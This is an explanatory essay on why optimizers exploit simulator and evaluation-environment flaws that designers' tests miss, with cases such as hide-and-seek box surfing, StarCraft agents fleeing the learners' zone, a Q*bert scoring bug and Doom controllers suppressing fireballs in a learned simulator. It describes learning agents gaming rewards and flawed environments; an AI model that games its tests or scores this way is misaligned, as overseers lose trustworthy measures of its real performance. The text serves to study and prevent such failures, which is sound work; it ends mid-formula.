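# Why optimizers find simulator flaws that designers' own testing misses

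## What does it mean for an optimizer to exploit a simulator?

A simulator is a program that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action, and that people use in place of the real world. Robot builders depend on simulators more than most because a robot that learns by trial and error needs a great many trials, and on real hardware each one takes time, wears out parts and may injure somebody. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, gives the usual reasons for running the trials in software: the data come faster, more cheaply and more safely. Testing has also moved into simulation. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes evaluation as the bottleneck in robot learning, because tests on real robots are slow and hard to reproduce, whereas a simulated test can start from the same conditions every time.

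Every simulator is an approximation. Muratore and colleagues trace its errors to omitted physical effects, wrongly estimated parameters, and the division of continuous time into small steps so that a computer can solve the equations of motion. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend under load, and that few model the battery. A real battery's voltage sags when the motors draw a lot of current, so the real robot has less torque than the simulated one when it tries to accelerate. Better engineering reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. *GAUGE* (2026) compares physics engines with repeated real measurements over 22 families of task, from rigid blocks to cloth, and finds that each engine did well on some families but none was accurate on all of them.

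Some simulators contain no hand-written physics. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the next situation from the current one. The idea also applies outside robotics. A video game, a software test suite or a program that checks answers produces a result that stands in for real success, and the term *evaluation environment* covers all of these.

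### A robot that earns points for speed

Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a standard practice task for learning algorithms, is a simple but complete example. The robot is a two-dimensional animal with one back leg and one front leg, and the MuJoCo physics engine computes how it moves.

The *state* is the information the simulator uses to compute what happens next, which here is the positions and speeds of the body parts. The robot's controller receives 17 of these 18 numbers, because the task leaves out the distance covered so far. An *action* is a set of six numbers between −1 and 1, each setting the torque at one joint, and the controller chooses a new action every 0.05 simulated seconds. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In practice it is usually a neural network that takes in the 17 numbers and outputs the six.

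The simulator gives the robot a *reward* after every step. In Half Cheetah, the reward is the forward speed in metres per second minus a penalty for effort, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. The penalty is 0.6 at full effort in all six joints, so a robot moving at 5 metres per second receives at least 4.4 points per step. The reward has no term for posture or gait, and a run lasts 1,000 steps whatever the robot does. Before the effort penalty, a cheetah sliding on its back would receive the same reward per metre as one galloping.

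The *return* is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually discounted. For a policy π it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *t* is the step number and *T* is the length of the run, 1,000 steps in this case. The state at step *t* is *s*ₜ, the action the policy chooses is *a*ₜ, and *r* is the reward for that pair. 𝔼 is an average over many runs, since the starting position varies slightly at random. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that count toward the return, and is commonly estimated as 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 that gives 100 steps, or five seconds of running.

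An *optimizer* searches for the policy with the highest return. Reinforcement learning, for example, tries actions and shifts the policy toward those that led to more reward. Evolution keeps the best of a population of policies and varies them. Planning tries out sequences of actions in the simulator before committing to one. These methods all rank candidates by score and have no other information about what the designers wanted.

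The score here is the simulated return, J_sim(π), which a policy π collects in the simulator. J_real(π) is the return the same policy would collect on a real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute difference between the two the performance gap, and they distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The distinction matters because a simulator can be wrong about many things that a given policy never encounters. Usage varies, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses "reality gap" for the failure of the policy itself.

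### How designers check a simulator

Designers know that their simulators are imperfect, so they test them. In the most common test, called replay, engineers record a real robot's motion and the commands that produced it, run the same commands in the simulator, and measure how much the simulated motion differs from the recording. If the match is poor, they adjust the simulator's masses, friction and similar quantities until it improves. This procedure is called system identification.

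*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three widely used simulators, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. After the researchers tuned each simulator to match the recordings as closely as possible, the average error in position was 13.5% of the cube's width for Drake, 14.9% for Bullet and 25.1% for MuJoCo, with errors in orientation of 16 to 22 degrees. They judged this surprisingly good for collisions that do not bounce much, but found that the simulators generally failed to reproduce the bounce. A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the values that made the three simulators fit best were 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36. The tuned values were probably compensating for errors elsewhere in each model, which works only for motions like the recorded ones.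 Acosta and colleagues also remarked that the contact models in common simulators were "largely validated by visual inspection".

Validation has since become more thorough. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a 32.65-second recording of a person steering a two-armed robot by remote control, which they had kept out of the tuning, and replayed it in simulation. The joint angles were off by 0.35 to 2 degrees. They then ran complete tasks, such as sorting objects and handling cloth, on real robots and in matching simulated scenes. Over 22 pairings of a robot with a task, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly) and differed on average by 0.04. That is about as good as published validation gets. However, all the policies compared had received their task training on data from real robots, and none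 came from a search inside the simulator.

A third check is to run a controller that is already known to work. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) took a working walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal D and ran it in several learned simulators. A simulator passed if the robot fell in no more than 10% of runs and followed its speed commands at least 80% as well as in a conventional physics model.

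Learned simulators are usually judged by their *one-step error*, which is how wrong they are when predicting a single step from a true state. But a policy trains on *rollouts*, runs of many steps in which each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate. A simulator with a smaller one-step error can therefore be much less accurate over a rollout. One simulator that Singh trained on 6 million recorded steps had a one-step error of 0.101, in units of the normal spread of each quantity, compared with 0.122 for the model that ANYmal researchers had released. After a rollout of 368 steps, about seven seconds of walking, the error was 5.88 for Singh's simulator and 0.72 for the released model.

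Each of these tests covers only some situations. The *validation distribution* is the set of states and actions that the designers' tests covered, such as the tosses in the recording, the motions a person commanded by remote control, or the gait of a trusted walking policy. A policy's *visitation distribution* is the share of time it spends in each state and action. A galloping cheetah and one sliding on its back have very different visitation distributions in the same simulator, so a recording of galloping provides hardly any evidence about the slide.

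The same caution applies to *fidelity*, how closely a simulator matches the real system. The term means little without a specified measure and set of states. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in dynamics as an average over states and actions drawn from the real system, so a state that the real system never enters adds nothing to the average, however wrong the simulator is there.

### Flaws and exploits

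A *simulator flaw* is a state and action for which the simulator's prediction is wrong. Every simulator has flaws by this definition, and most are small, but some are large. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a large one in PhysX, the physics engine under several current robot benchmarks. In one case, a robot places a can correctly in a basket. A fixed threshold in the collision code then makes the engine register an overlap, typically of about two centimetres, between the can and the thin basket wall, though the two do not touch. The engine removes this overlap in a single four-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the benchmark records a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations went wrong in the same way.

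This flaw lowers the policy's score, and an optimizer that met it in training would learn to place cans more cautiously. Other flaws raise the score. An *exploit* is a policy whose score depends on a simulator flaw and which does worse in reality than in simulation, so that J_sim(π) is well above J_real(π). *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the gain a "virtual" improvement and attributes it to any optimization method, since all simulators are imperfect. Despite the name, an exploit requires no cunning. A search that keeps whatever scores well will keep exploits too, even if nothing in it represents the fact that the simulator is wrong.

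Singh's audit gives a clear example. Singh trained several learned simulators on 200 seconds of recorded trotting in which the robot never fell, trained policies inside them, and then tested the policies in a separate physics model that stood in for reality. At most 0.2% of 512 runs inside the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 runs in the physics model. During simulated runs, these policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those of the trusted walking policy. The recording gave the simulators no examples of falling, and the optimizer settled on policies that scored well because the simulators failed to predict their falls. The pattern fits the definition, but Singh didn't use a real robot, so the size of the effect on hardware is unknown.

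When an optimizer exploits a simulator flaw, the reward may describe exactly what the designers want, but the simulated events that earn it would not happen on a real machine. In a better-known kind of failure, the designers reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game's mechanics worked correctly, and the fault lay in using the score as a stand-in for winning the race.

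In practice, a flawed reward can be hard to tell apart from flawed dynamics. Suppose Half Cheetah learns to slide on its back. The designers rewarded the wrong thing if a real machine would slide just as fast, but the dynamics are wrong if the simulated ground is more slippery than any real floor. The score and the video look the same in both cases, so only a measurement on real hardware would settle it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects first-hand accounts of such surprises, calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment's rules together specify the task. Even the boat's circling depended on a lagoon and on targets that came back. When agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics engine learned to win by running away for ever, their designers changed both the reward and the playing field.

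The most important distinction for simulators is between the policies a designer has tested and the policies an optimizer can reach. An evaluation environment is *sound* over a stated set of policies if a high score in it guarantees real success for every policy in the set. Close agreement on 22 pairings is good evidence about policies that resemble the ones compared. An optimizer searches a far larger set and returns the policy with the highest simulated score it can find, and that policy has repeatedly turned out to depend on an error that careful people had looked for and missed.

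## Which flaws have optimizers found that designers had missed?

Most of the well-documented exploits come from games. Games take little compute, so researchers can run hundreds of millions of attempts, and a spectator can usually see when play has stopped making sense. In the best-known cases, the flaw was in a hand-written physics engine, the code of a commercial video game, or a predictive neural network trained on recordings.

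### Hide-and-seek in MuJoCo

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Half Cheetah. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls. An agent could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object so that only its own team could unlock it. The seekers stood still for the first 40% of each 240-step game so that the hiders could prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps.

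Both teams learned by self-play, practising against each other as both improved, so a trick that helped one side became a problem for the other.

In the first builds of the hide-and-seek game, the ground had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to pick up a piece of wall, then ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers walled in the play area and added a 10-point penalty for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

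The agents then developed the kind of play the designers had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together into shelters and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything. The designers expected this to be the last development. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter.

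This "box surfing" works because the designers had made the movement action apply a force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Grabbing an object tied it to the agent, so an agent that stood on a box, grabbed it and then "walked" would carry the box along. A real person walks by pushing back against the floor. Someone standing on a box can push only against the box, which pushes the box backward as the person moves forward, so the pair gets no steady push across the floor.

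The hiders found a different flaw, in the engine itself. They could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which left the seekers with no ramp to use. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft. Zhou and colleagues describe the engine as letting two bodies overlap and then removing the overlap over several steps. That softness is a likely reason the ramp could get through, though nobody seems to have traced the event step by step.

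A comparison with recorded collisions might have exposed the ramp problem, but not the other two. The missing edge and the force without a floor came from rules the designers had written, and MuJoCo computed the consequences of those rules correctly.

The designers tracked statistics on play, such as how far boxes and ramps moved, but these would have been a poor way to detect surfing, since box movement rose only slightly when it began. They left surfing in the published version. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building a shelter, but their reward kept falling, probably because a team of one or two had too little time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues present surfing as the fifth of six stages of emergent strategy, and in their closing discussion they list it among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploited. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, admitted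 in a post about the project that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

### StarCraft II units that left the battlefield

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, designed to test whether separate learners can cooperate. A different agent controls each soldier on the learning side. Each agent sees only what is within 9 units of its soldier and can fire only at enemies within 6. The game's built-in, hand-written AI controls the opposing army, and success is measured by the share of battles won.

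The designers knew that the game's own AI might do some of the learners' work for them. In ordinary play, an idle soldier fires back without an order when an enemy attacks. The designers turned this behavior off for the learners' side by copying each type of soldier and changing two settings in the copies. They left the enemy's soldiers unchanged.

The game's AI could still help the learners in another way, which Jakob Foerster, one of the designers, described to Dharna and colleagues. In the first experiments, the team gave no intermediate reward for damaging the enemy. Rewards were rising, and training seemed to be going as planned. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's own AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", took back control of the soldiers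 and fought the battle. The wins were fair by the rules of the game, but the win rate no longer measured what the learners had learned about fighting.

The designers then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could not take over. Neither account gives the timing of this change relative to the soldiers' reflexes, so it may have been a precaution that blocked one route and missed another, or part of the repair.

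The flaw arose from the interaction between two programs, one of which, StarCraft II, is closed-source. To write *SMAClite*, a free replacement for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) had to reconstruct the game's behaviour from their own knowledge of it, a players' wiki, and trial and error. Samvelyan's team reached the game through an interface for researchers, which made it easy to overlook a rule about who commands a soldier outside the learners' zone.

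The same project also produced a clear case of a faulty reward, though the game itself worked as its makers intended. With intermediate rewards switched on, agents earned points for damaging enemies' health and the energy shields that some soldiers carry. Because the shields grow back, the agents learned to leave shielded enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched this as well, but some of the flaw appears to have survived. Four years later, Michalski and colleagues, describing the challenge's default settings, warn that the total reward can exceed its nominal maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate.

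### A million points in Q*bert

Q*bert is a 1980s Atari game in which the player hops between platforms while being chased by enemies. Its designers finished it decades before anyone trained a neural network on it, and by 2018 the Atari games had been a standard test for learning algorithms for several years. If long use by many people were enough to find an environment's flaws, Q*bert should have had few left to discover.

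*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compared two evolution strategies on eight Atari games. The simpler one, an algorithm from the 1970s, starts from one neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It makes 798 copies, adds random noise to each, plays one game with each copy, takes a weighted average of the 50 best scorers as the next network, and repeats. It uses only the final scores, not the individual moves. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

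The researchers watched the resulting policies play and found two odd solutions in Q*bert. In one, the player waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies too. Killing it earns enough points for an extra life, so the player can do this over and over. Like the boat that circled the lagoon, the player is exploiting a loophole in the rules.

The other solution depends on a bug. The player completes the first level and then hops from platform to platform in a seemingly random order. The game does not advance to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to almost a million before time runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this happens.

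The trick often failed. In 30 test games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, the network scored low in 22. The other eight raised its average to 263,242 points. The two other training runs with the same algorithm averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the best run of the rival algorithm averaged 12,775. The researchers did not fix the game. They posted a video, listed the bug among the paper's contributions, and reported the inflated average in the same table as the ordinary ones. Anyone who read only the averages would conclude that one algorithm had learned to play Q*bert about twenty times better than the other.

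Q*bert has no real system to compare the game with. Its points are real and mislead only someone who takes them as a measure of skill. Hide-and-seek can likewise be compared only with its designers' idea of how a playground should behave. Only a simulator that copies something else can show how large the gap between a simulated and a true score can become.

### Simulators learned from recordings

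Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built such a copy of a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games by a player who acted at random, and trained two neural networks on the recordings. The first compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. The second predicted the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's action and its memory of the game so far, and also predicted whether the player would die. The second network could replace the game by running on its own predictions. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 numbers in a small controller to find the version that survived longest inside this learned simulator.

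The learned simulator looked like a good copy of the real game. The player could not walk through the side walls, several fireballs could be in the air at once, and being hit was fatal. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that it often got the number of monsters wrong. In their first experiments, they also found that the controller had learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting at all during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

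*World Models* explains that a policy can score well in a learned simulator and fail in the real game, usually because it visits states far from the training data, where the predictions are wrong. This is plausible here because a random player survives only about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained little about how the game continues for someone who keeps dodging. The paper also notes that the controller received the second network's internal memory as an input. This gave it something closer to a view of the game engine's working memory, while a human player sees only the screen. The search could therefore find movements that pushed that memory into a convenient state.

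Ha and Schmidhuber tried to fix this by adding randomness. Their second network gives several possible next frames with probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the simulator's choice among them is. A higher temperature makes the simulated fireballs less predictable and a trick for suppressing them less reliable. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each controller in 100 games of real Doom.

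| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | not applicable | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures the controllers came close to a perfect score in simulation and did slightly worse than random play in the game. At a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, because the predictions get stuck on one kind of outcome. Almost any policy would have scored about 2,000 there, so the gap reflects a simulator without its only danger, and finding the flaw took almost no search. The result at 1.00 is more informative because the monsters did shoot fireballs, and the simulator still overstated the controller's survival by about a third. The best real score, at 1.15, beat the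 820 that then led the public ranking for this task, but the researchers needed scores from the real game to know that 1.15 was the right setting.

The pattern recurred in robotics, where ANYmal walking policies fell in every run outside their learned simulators. Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to a fall and checked whether they predicted it within the next 0.2 seconds. They did so in 0 to 12% of cases. The released ANYmal model missed all 8 such falls of its own policy.

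The simulators failed to predict a fall a fraction of a second away even when they started from a true history, so these failures differ from the errors that build up over a long rollout. Policy training also kept putting the simulators in unfamiliar situations, since only 12.8% of the speed commands it used were near any of the 21 commands in the recording. Singh calls the simulators "accurate on held-out recordings and useless for policy training". A penalty that lowers the reward wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain did not fix the simulators on its own.

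Fireballs could disappear from the Doom simulator, and the robot never fell in Singh's simulators. Both simulators could therefore omit the event that should have ended the run, which let policies score very well when they should have failed. A second environment exposed the problem each time, the real game for Doom and a conventional physics model for the robot.

### How common are such cases?

*AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna and colleagues, has 26 anecdotes that represent the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, the scientists involved tell the story for the first time, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The anecdotes are good evidence about mechanisms. Foerster, for example, could say what the StarCraft agents were doing because he was there. But he was describing experiments from about seven years earlier, and he doesn't say how many training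 runs there were or what share of them went wrong.

A collection of surprising cases also cannot show how often optimizers exploit simulator flaws. Researchers report surprising exploits but not the many uneventful training runs, which makes exploits look more common than they are. Exploits that nobody notices go unreported too, which makes them look rarer. Nobody knows the sizes of these opposing biases, so the number of known cases does not set a useful upper or lower limit on the rate.

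Fame also affects which examples get collected. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes how a planner for Half Cheetah, tuned until its behaviour became spectacular, went viral on Twitter and then entered DeepMind's list of such examples. The collections also overlap. Only six of the 26 anecdotes are in the chapter on weaknesses of the training environment, and one of those is about a physical circuit that evolved into a radio receiver. Hide-and-seek, the StarCraft hand-over and the Doom fireballs are three of the other five. Lists and surveys that repeat them do not add new evidence.

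For one purpose, though, a single case is enough. A claim that an environment is sound over every policy an optimizer can reach is false if one reachable policy scores well and fails, and the Doom controllers did exactly that. How often a developer should expect this in a new simulator is a separate matter, and it needs a count. One way to define the rate is

$$\text{exploit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_i) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_i) > \delta\right]$$

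Here *N* is the number of training runs, πᵢ is the final policy from run *i*, and the bracket counts 1 when the simulated return exceeds the real one by more than a margin δ. Researchers have to fix the list of environments and optimizers before seeing any results, or the sample will consist of the interesting cases. They also have to test every final policy, including those that look normal, on the real system or a trustworthy substitute, and set δ large enough that ordinary inaccuracy does not count as an exploit. Even then, the answer holds only for the optimizers and the amount of training in the sample.

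The Atari experiments allow a crude version of this count. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report 24 full-length training runs for each of their two algorithms, three on each of eight games. In one of the 48 runs, or about 2%, the average score is high enough to reveal the Q*bert bug. This figure excludes any bug that raises the score only modestly, and it comes from eight old games with relatively simple rules.

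Zhou and colleagues took much more careful measurements, but of how often a flaw occurs, not how often it is exploited. Their software records every physics step of a simulated robot test and flags any object that has just touched something and then moves faster than the robot's push or gravity can explain. Human raters checked the flagged clips frame by frame. The software can also replay a test exactly with one engine setting changed, to see whether the outcome changes. They ran a policy called LingBot-VA on all 50 tasks of the RoboTwin benchmark. On the five tasks where the robot puts an object into a thin-walled container, 40 of its 44 failures contained a false contact of the kind that threw the can out of the basket. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures did, for a total of 52 of 190, or 27%.

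A false contact may occur during a failed test without causing the failure. The benchmark reported a success rate of 83.1% on the five container tasks. Replaying the flagged tests with a limit on how fast the engine may push the object away raises the rate to 87.3%, and leaving them out instead raises it to 98.0%. Without further assumptions, the rate in an engine that never threw objects could be between 75.8% and 98.5%. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the faulty threshold in the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new tests, compared with 89 before, and no false contacts appeared.

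This flaw mostly lowered the policy's score. Even so, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful tests on the container tasks contained a false contact. Most of these were on the can task, where an ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket. Counting exploits with the same tool would require running it on policies that an optimizer had trained for many millions of steps inside the flawed engine, on tasks where a sudden launch raises the score.

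## Why does the designers' own testing miss these flaws?

Most of the designers in these cases had tested their environments, some carefully, and lack of effort does little to explain why they missed the flaws. Designers mostly try out behaviour they expect to see, and even a long test covers only a tiny part of the situations a simulator can produce. They also usually report quality as an average, which can look good while a few errors are very large.

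### Designers test the behaviour they expect

When people always respect a constraint, designers easily leave it out of the code. They then leave it out of the tests too, since whoever writes the tests usually makes the same assumption. For example, children playing hide-and-seek don't pick up a wall and run far away with it, and the designers of the simulated game wrote no rule against this until the hiders did it. The designers also let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, which causes no trouble as long as the agents stand on the floor.

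*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that people who test ordinary software have this habit, running about four times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests meant to challenge it. Expertise and a complete specification may weaken the habit, but skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still showed the bias. Replaying a robot's recorded motion in a simulator is also a confirming test, because engineers record the motions the robot is supposed to make.

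A missing feature is harder still to notice. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. A car trained there would confidently keep driving near a real ambulance. No test inside that simulator would reveal this flaw, because the situation cannot occur there.

Designers' expectations shape a learned simulator through the recordings used to train it. People mostly record robots that do the task properly, so the training data contains few failures and the network tends to predict success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a real robot that failed to lift a milk carton, while the model under test generated a clean grasp and lift.

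Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often this happens. They took successful demonstrations from a simulated benchmark of household tasks, altered the actions (a weaker grip, for example, or an early release), and ran the altered sequences to see which failed. A published learned simulator rated 79% of the 484 verified failures as likely successes, and it was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. Retraining it with such failures included reduced the 79% to 30%, but raised the share of successful runs that it wrongly predicted would fail from 31% to 38%. Training on failures made by altering successful runs improved the simulator's ability to tell failures from successes far more than training on the same number of ordinary failures by a policy.

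### Test runs cover very little of the state space

Half Cheetah's state consists of 18 numbers and its action of six, so each step involves 24 numbers. Suppose a tester divides each number's range in half and counts a combination of halves as covered once a test run has entered it. There are 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, so a test of a million steps (a thousand full runs) can cover at most 6% of them. If the tester divides each range into ten parts instead, there are 10²⁴ combinations, and a million steps can cover at most one in 10¹⁸. The ANYmal robot has 45 state numbers and 12 joint commands, so even dividing each range in half gives about 10¹⁷ combinations.

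This count exaggerates the problem. Many of the combinations are physically impossible, and a simulator that is accurate at one point is usually accurate close by, so each test step also gives evidence about nearby points. That evidence is less reliable when objects make contact, because a simulator's prediction can change abruptly when two bodies come near each other. The PhysX flaw that threw cans out of baskets depended on a fixed threshold in the collision code, so tests that stayed on the safe side of the threshold would not have revealed it.

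Long tests also tend to revisit the same states. ANYmal's recorded trot repeats every 0.54 seconds, so the 200-second recording contains about 370 nearly identical strides.

Expert demonstrations have a worse defect, because experts avoid the situations in which a less able policy gets into trouble. Ramakrishnan and colleagues showed this with Catcher, a simple game in which a player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The agent learned in a version where all fruit was good. In a second version, representing the real world, some of the fruit was bad, and standing directly beneath a bad fruit cost 100 points. The agent could not tell good fruit from bad. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the states in which the agent would make a mistake, using expert feedback on a limited number of states. They scored the classifier with the F1 measure, which combines the share of dangerous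 states it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

With feedback on randomly chosen states, the classifier scored 0.99 on states it had not seen, but with the expert's demonstrations it scored about 0.46. When only serious mistakes counted as errors, demonstrations scored even lower, between 0.15 and 0.27, against 0.70 to 0.83 for random states. The expert moved away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations had no examples of a paddle close to bad fruit. The researchers admit that feedback on random states is unrealistic, because a person can't step into arbitrary states of the real world to judge them.

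*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that learned simulators' prediction errors concentrate in states and actions that are sparse in the training data. The usual benchmarks rarely test these states and actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of the benchmarks, notes that evaluation suites for learned simulators score the predictions but never carry out actions chosen using them. A high score therefore shows that the predictions are good, but not that acting on them will accomplish the task.

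### What a clean test establishes

Suppose each step of a simulator has the same unknown probability *p* of being wrong, and testers check *n* independent steps without finding an error. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes, and statisticians take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which the chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

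The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications in series of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that the exact limit isn't hard to compute, and the approximation is very accurate when *n* is large. A million steps without an error therefore give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 in a million.

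Policy training takes so many steps that even a low error rate can produce many errors. In Singh's experiments with the ANYmal robot, 4,096 simulated robots each took 100 steps per update for 500 updates, or about 205 million steps in all. At 3 errors per million steps, training would encounter about 600 errors, even if the policy visited exactly the situations that the testers had checked.

The rule also requires independent trials, and successive steps of a walking robot are closely related. The ANYmal recording has 10,000 steps, but only 20 separate stretches long enough to test a 400-step run. In an earlier analysis, Singh counted 3,200 overlapping stretches as separate evidence when they came from only four independent ones, and Singh lists this among the project's errors. For falls, each of the recording's ten walks is one trial. None ended in a fall, so the exact upper limit on the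 chance of a fall is 26% per walk.

Above all, the limit applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. Let *d*_val be the validation distribution and *d*_π the visitation distribution of some policy π. Then the policy's rate of simulator errors satisfies

$$\text{error rate}(\pi) \;\le\; C\cdot\frac{3}{n}, \qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{val}}(s,a)}$$

Here *C* is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than the tests do. If *C* is 1,000, a million clean test steps still allow errors in 0.3% of the policy's steps, or about one every seven seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. If the policy ever reaches a state-action pair that the tests could never reach, *C* is infinite and the clean tests set no limit on the error rate.

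Software testing has a related limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft and reactor control require. They consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

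Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

Running several independently written programs and taking the majority answer can still miss errors, because the programs may share mistakes. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Simulator designers have the same problem when they compare physics engines. Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet all generally failed to reproduce the bounce of the tossed cube, so agreement among them would have been poor evidence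 that they were right.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. Simulators run fast, but checking a simulated step requires a real measurement. The cube study had 550 recorded tosses, and even if the simulator had matched every one perfectly, the upper limit on its error rate would have been about 0.5%.

Later writers broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that testers can scientifically justify only modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a useful reliability figure is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in all of them. A robot simulator doesn't need to be right to one part in a billion, so the argument about test duration matters less here than in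 aviation. Butler and Finelli's assumption that each input has a constant probability of causing a failure is more relevant, because an optimizer changes which inputs the simulator receives, and the probability of failure changes with them.

### Averages hide rare, large errors

Designers also know that a simulator is never exactly right, so they seldom count clean steps. They measure the size of the error and report its average. If *e*(*s*, *a*) is the error of the prediction for state *s* and action *a*, the average and the worst case over a set *S* of states and actions are

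$$\bar e = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{val}}}\big[e(s,a)\big], \qquad e_{\max} = \max_{(s,a)\in S} e(s,a)$$

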